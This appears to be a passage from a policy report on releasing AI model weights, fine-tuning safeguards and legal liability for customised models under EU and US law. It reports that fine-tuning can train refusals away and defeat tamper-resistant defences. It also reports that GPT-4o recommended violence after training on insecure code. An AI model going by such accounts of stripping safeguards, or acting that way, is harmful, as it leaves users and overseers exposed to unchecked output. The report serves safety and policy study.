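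Giving the weights to a small group first is riskier, because one careless recipient can leak them, as happened with both LLaMA and Miqu. Withholding the weights altogether mainly gains time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between the best closed and open models at about four months. If a company withholds a model with a dangerous ability, people may be able to download a similar one from another company about four months later. That can still be enough time to fix the weaknesses that such a model would help attackers exploit.

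DeepSeek published its rules for releasing weights on 3 December 2026. It approves hosted and open release separately, and tests every model it intends to open without the safeguards of its hosted service, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area the model gets one of three grades:

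| Grade | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's limits, and the committee's approval |

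The reasoning behind L1 is that a model weaker than one people can already download adds little danger. That is sensible for a single release, but the baseline rises whenever another company publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek's next model could then drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer, so the least cautious company has some influence over the ratings of everyone who uses such a scale. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and teams, who invite outside experts when they see a need. 刘 doubts that companies will always follow voluntary rules that conflict with their commercial interests.

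Testing without filters is necessary, but it doesn't show what the model could do after someone has trained it further. OpenAI tried to find out before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was weaker than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had not rated as highly dangerous in either field, but slightly better at biology than existing open models. Fine-tuning a model this way is a more useful test for open weights than counting refusals, because a customiser can train refusals away, sometimes by accident.

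A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models performed normally on unrelated tests and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what models protected by later safety training could withstand.

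The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone provided, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also suits some risks much better than others. Making a biological weapon takes specialised knowledge, but a model needs none to write a threatening letter or flirt with a child. A company that removed every text from which a model could learn those things would have little training data left. Developers also have to filter the data before training, and one that discovers a gap in its filter after months of training cannot easily correct it.

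Other researchers try to make safety training itself harder to undo. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed a well-known method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, they repeatedly simulate someone fine-tuning the model for harm, and adjust the weights so that the safeguards survive. In simplified form, the training minimises

*L*(safety after the simulated attack) + λ · *L*(ordinary tasks before it),

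where *L* is again the average error and λ now sets the importance of keeping the model useful. In their tests the safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of hostile training. Qi, Wei and colleagues then showed, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that modest changes to the tests could make such defences fail. A defence trained against simulated attacks has been prepared for those attacks, and the real customiser may do something else.

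Results from 2026 are not much more reassuring. Even the model that refused most often in Akram and colleagues' small test failed to refuse half of the harmful requests. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was releasing the weights, and reports strong safeguards in every category it measured. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only about one point. But a model that reliably refuses harmful requests at release may stop doing so after a customiser trains it on database queries. Meta recommends that customisers add their own safeguards.

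For now, the evidence favours filtering training data to keep a few kinds of specialised knowledge out of a model, but nobody has a dependable way to make ordinary good behaviour permanent. Developers should therefore make release decisions on the assumption that someone will remove the model's refusals.

### The case for releasing weights

Supporters of open release see much of this loss of control as a benefit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, as Fortune reported in August. Meta also has commercial reasons to make this argument. Fortune suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has since kept its own strongest model closed. The argument still deserves an answer, because a company with the power to shut down every harmful variant could use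 it on harmless ones too.

Perplexity made R1 1776, an uncensored version of DeepSeek's R1, from the weights DeepSeek had released. If DeepSeek had offered R1 only on its own servers, it could have refused to allow the customisation or withdrawn the customised model later. American companies that keep their models on their own servers have different rules, but their customisers still have to accept those rules and any later changes.

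Independence from the developer also has practical benefits. Customisers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini will lose their models in January, but someone who fine-tuned Gemma can keep the same version for ten years, with the same tests still valid, if they maintain it themselves. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal, where a hosted model would not work.

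Published weights also let outsiders check a company's claims. Researchers needed weights to compare different models' units, to read a model's activations and to measure exactly how fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. A base-model developer could privately offer vetted researchers the same access, which would keep most of the scientific benefit without a public release. But the developer would then choose its own examiners and could drop any whose findings embarrassed it. Having an outside body decide who gets access would be a better compromise, though it wouldn't help the farmers or the broadcaster.

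The harms from open release fall largely on people who had no part in the decision. If Muse Spark Open has a dangerous fault, Meta can only publish a corrected version, announce the fault and hope that customisers switch. Careful customisers will switch, but those Meta would most like to reach have the least reason to do so.

How much the developer's loss of control matters depends on the model. If even the worst modified version could do little that people cannot already do with other downloads, keeping the model closed protects almost nobody and deprives many people of something useful. The case for release is much weaker if the model would give thousands of strangers a new and dangerous ability, because the developer cannot recall the weights if it has misjudged the risk. Most variants are far less dangerous, but they can still do lesser harm. If a talking teddy bear ran on published weights,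 the developer could not cut off its access to the model, as happened with Kumma, so the best protection left to parents might be shops refusing to sell it.

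## Who answers for a variant in law

If a talking teddy bear gives a child dangerous advice, the toymaker can blame the model, and the company that trained the model can blame the toymaker. European Union law now divides some of the responsibility between them. American courts mostly have to divide it using general rules about negligence and defective products.

### What customisers have a right to know

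The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the *provider*, the person or company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. A base-model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, while a customiser who builds a product on it is usually the provider of a separate AI system.

The model's provider must give documentation to anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 53* (official text as of July 2026) requires this documentation to explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for customisers to meet their own duties under the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, usage policy, size, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data.

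This list does not include safety test results, which the provider keeps in a separate file that regulators can request. A tenants' association that wants to fine-tune a model could argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without knowing how easily the model's refusals weaken, but the Act does not name that information. Article 53 also does not require customisers to tell the base-model developer what they have built, so if OpenAI wants a list of everyone making toys with its models, it has to demand one by contract.

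A base-model developer is exempt from this duty to inform customisers if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a licence may require credit and similar terms for copies, but may not otherwise restrict how people use the model. Google's Gemma 4 could therefore qualify, but Meta's Llama 4 could not, because it comes with a list of forbidden uses. So a developer that drops its usage policy may avoid the duty to document its model for customisers, although people who run the weights themselves probably need that documentation most.

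### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

Fine-tuning can make a customiser the provider of a new general-purpose model, but the Act does not specify when. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

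Suppose a base model has 200 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train. The line is then 10²⁵ operations, and a fine-tune of 10²¹ is a ten-thousandth of that. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 10²¹ operations would cover about 830 million tokens. Three passes over the association's 500 letters, at 500 tokens each, would take about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. To reach the line, the association would have to train on more than 8 trillion tokens, which would have cost over $200 million at the price OpenAI once charged for fine-tuning GPT-4o.

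Customisers often do not know how much computing the original model took to train. If they cannot find out or estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the Act's general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model.

A customiser whose modification is large enough to make them a provider has to document only the modification, summarise the data used for it and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the customiser takes on the full duties for such models and must notify the Commission. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently be large enough, and its *General FAQ* calls it exceptional for a customiser to become a provider in this way.

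The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Training on the 6,000 examples of insecure code that led GPT-4o to recommend violence would fall far below the threshold, as would training on the harmless database queries that weakened GPT-4.1's refusals. In such cases the customiser has no duty to document or test the result as a new model, and the base-model developer's documentation describes the original. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot foresee how larger changes will affect systemic risk, which implies that the provider should take smaller changes into account. But only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess such risks, and the assessment covers large-scale dangers, not wrong advice about an eviction.

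With hosted fine-tuning, it may also be unclear who modified the model. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. If OpenAI runs the training and keeps the weights, a regulator might treat OpenAI as the modifier, even though the customiser chose the training examples.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it reports the same threshold for such models as the Commission's text of 18 July 2025. The amendments of July 2026 did not change Article 53. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027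 to comply.

### When a new purpose is enough

A customiser can take on heavier duties without changing the model's weights, because the Act also regulates AI systems according to their purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chat system. The company writes a prompt template, sends it to the system with CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system. It must then manage risks, arrange human oversight and have the system assessed against the Act's requirements.

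| What the customiser does | Likely role under the AI Act | When the relevant duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Instructs a model to answer tenants' questions | Provider of an ordinary AI system, which must make clear that users are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Instructs a model to rank job applicants | Provider of a high-risk AI system | 2 December 2027 |
| Fine-tunes a model with 10²¹ operations | No new role from the fine-tuning itself, in the example above | Depends on the purpose |
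| Fine-tunes a model with over a third of the original computing | Provider of a new general-purpose model, as well as any role its purpose creates | Already in force |

Some cases are less clear. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose work on this subject had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose AI assistant. If the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates, the company might become the provider of a high-risk system without having built anything. Setting the threshold for provider status too low would turn many ordinary customers into providers.

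When a customiser changes a system's purpose in this way, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must still help. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which the EU amended in July 2026, requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives a base-model developer a reason to forbid such uses rather than allow them under conditions as Anthropic does. A customiser who ignored the ban would then have a provider's duties and less help meeting them.

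A ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service may not keep the developer's own system out of the high-risk category. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, classification under the Commission's draft guidelines depends on how a company actually presents its system. If its API examples show customers how to screen job applicants, a general clause against high-risk uses will not exempt the system.

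Replacing the underlying model can also create work for a customiser. In another of CERRE's examples, a vendor puts a newer general-purpose model into an approved recruiting system, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. If the original assessment did not allow for such an update, the system may need a new assessment. A customiser with a high-risk product should therefore plan for its base model's retirement when it first has the product assessed.

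High-risk duties start later, on 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products, including toys such as teddy bears. They apply only if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The July 2026 amendments also prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. The prohibition includes general-purpose image, video and audio systems whose providers could foresee such output and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, so a provider cannot simply blame the person who typed the request.

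### Who pays for the damage

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not set out who must compensate an injured person. The new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, covers compensation for products put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of the finished product and, if a defective component caused the fault, against the component's manufacturer. The component's manufacturer has a defence if the fault came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

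If a bear like Kumma injured a child, a court might therefore have to decide whether the model was defective or the toymaker had chosen and instructed it badly. Sending the same questions to the toy and to the unmodified base model, as researchers did with custom GPTs, would help answer this. If only the toy gave the dangerous answer, the toymaker's changes would be the likely cause. If both gave it, the answer might still be acceptable for an adult, and the toymaker might be at fault for putting a model meant for adults in a toy.

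Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. The Commission's one-third threshold does not apply to liability law. A customiser whose small fine-tune makes a model dangerous could therefore owe compensation, even though the AI Act does not treat the customiser as a model provider.

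In the United States, claims like these depend largely on state law. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* came close to testing a model supplier's liability. A Florida mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She also sued Google, arguing that it had contributed the technology behind the product. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including one that Google was liable as a component manufacturer. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case established only that such a claim can survive an early attempt to dismiss it.

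American courts often hold a component's supplier liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. A base-model developer that only sells API access would be in a stronger position under this rule than one whose engineers helped design the toy. Listing review probably doesn't count as helping with the design, but the settlement did not resolve that kind of question.

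California has passed three laws that bear on the issue, all in effect since 1 January 2026:

- AB 316 applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system. They cannot defend themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or that somebody else was partly at fault.
- SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to take precautions over suicide and to protect minors, and lets injured users sue. The operator is whoever offers the chatbot to users, so this will often be the customiser.
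- SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

None of these laws makes a base-model developer automatically liable for what a customiser builds. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, but this inquiry gathers information and does not assign liability.

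### Directories under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may give customisers rights when a base-model developer removes their listing. It defines an *online platform* as a service that stores information at a user's request and makes it available to the public. A directory seems to fit this definition, since customisers submit listings and the base-model developer stores and displays them. Connected tools fit less clearly because they run on the customiser's server, but their listings are on the directory.

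OpenAI's reports also suggest, but do not prove, that the GPT Store is an online platform. OpenAI listed third-party GPTs and the GPT Store among the services covered by its DSA report for 2024. In 2025 it reported partly under Article 24(1), which applies to online platforms, but it also runs public forums that would qualify without the store. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT as a whole is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform.

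Under the DSA, anyone can report illegal content to such a service. Coimisiún na Meán (2024), Ireland's media regulator, explains that the company must decide on the report in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way, and tell the person its decision. A custom GPT that directs users to malware could be reported under this procedure. One that writes students' essays may break OpenAI's rules without breaking the law, so the procedure would not require OpenAI to respond to a complaint about it.

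A company that removes a listing must also give the customiser its reasons, including the facts, the rule it applied and whether it used automated tools. OpenAI's notice to the maker of Video Summarizer AI would fall short of this standard because it identified no specific violation, but OpenAI sent it shortly before these duties took effect in February 2024. On an online platform, the customiser has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the company may not use software alone to decide the complaint. The customiser can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the company.

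Complaints may well be worth making, because platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts since the DSA began, according to Hayes Solicitors' *Digital Services Act Enters Enforcement Phase and New Compliance Pressures Emerge*. If a base-model developer's directory is a platform, the developer cannot avoid these duties by reserving the right to remove listings without notice, as Anthropic does. The rules fit API customers such as FoloToy much less well, because those customers do not ask the developer to publish anything.

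On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027, the designation will require OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors, and submit to independent audits.

ChatGPT's DSA designation rests on its search function, not its directory. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the search function's EU audience at 159.1 million users, above the threshold of 45 million a month. They think OpenAI may also have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not yet decided. A similar argument might apply to plugins that search or supply information during a chat. If the Commission accepted it,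 approved researchers could ask OpenAI for data on how many dangerous submissions its review catches, which nobody outside the company can currently measure.

### Judging competitors' products

The base-model developer often competes with the customisers it reviews. OpenAI, for example, sells a coding agent and also sells model access to companies that make rival agents. It can reject a competitor's plugin, feature its own product more prominently, or learn from usage data which products are worth copying.

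A developer may restrict access for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did in June 2025 when it sharply reduced direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave two reasons, neither of which concerned safety. He said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic had limited computing capacity. A supplier may be entitled to choose its customers, but Windsurf's users lost a service because of a dispute they had no part in.

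Meta's rules for WhatsApp raised a similar concern. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service, while its own assistant remained in the app. Meta argued that the chatbots strained systems built for another purpose. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms during an ongoing investigation.

Developers also have good safety reasons to want broad powers, since they sometimes have to act on suspicion and keep their detection methods secret. But a notice that mentions only "suspicious signals" looks the same whether the developer has stopped a fraudster or excluded a competitor.

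Ordinary competition law gives customisers limited help, because the stricter rules on a single company's conduct generally apply only if that company has substantial market power. FoloToy and Project December both found other models, which suggests that access to a model is not always hard to replace. A place in ChatGPT's directory may be harder to replace, because a customiser cannot reach the same users through a competitor's assistant.

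The EU's Digital Markets Act could impose stricter duties on OpenAI without a finding that it had abused its position. The Act restricts how designated "gatekeepers" treat competitors, for instance by banning them from favouring their own services in search rankings. It does not list generative AI as a separate category, but it covers search engines, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could eventually become a gatekeeper if it meets the further tests. Even then, the rules on search might not cover the plugin directory.

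Some proposals for safer customisation would give base-model developers more power over their competitors. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers clarifying liability law, issuing voluntary guidance, and placing legal duties directly on companies that modify models. It warns that there are many such companies and that direct duties could be hard to apply and could stifle innovation. It concludes that regulators will probably need to make base-model developers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which changes customisers can make. Such a duty would give a developer a legal reason to refuse a modification that it might also want to refuse for commercial reasons.

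Outside checks could make it easier to tell the two apart. An auditor could submit the developer's own plugins to the developer's listing review under another company's name and compare the results with those for similar products. It could also compare rejection rates. If a directory rejected 36% of 200 plugins that competed with the developer's products and 24% of 2,000 others, the difference would probably not be due to chance, but the competing plugins might request more dangerous permissions. The auditor would have to examine individual cases to find out.

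When a customiser disputes a removal, an independent reviewer could examine the confidential evidence and tell the customiser whether it supports the developer's stated reason. In urgent cases, the developer could suspend the model before the review. The dispute bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act are a starting point, but their decisions would have to be binding to protect a customiser from a developer that wanted to take over its market.
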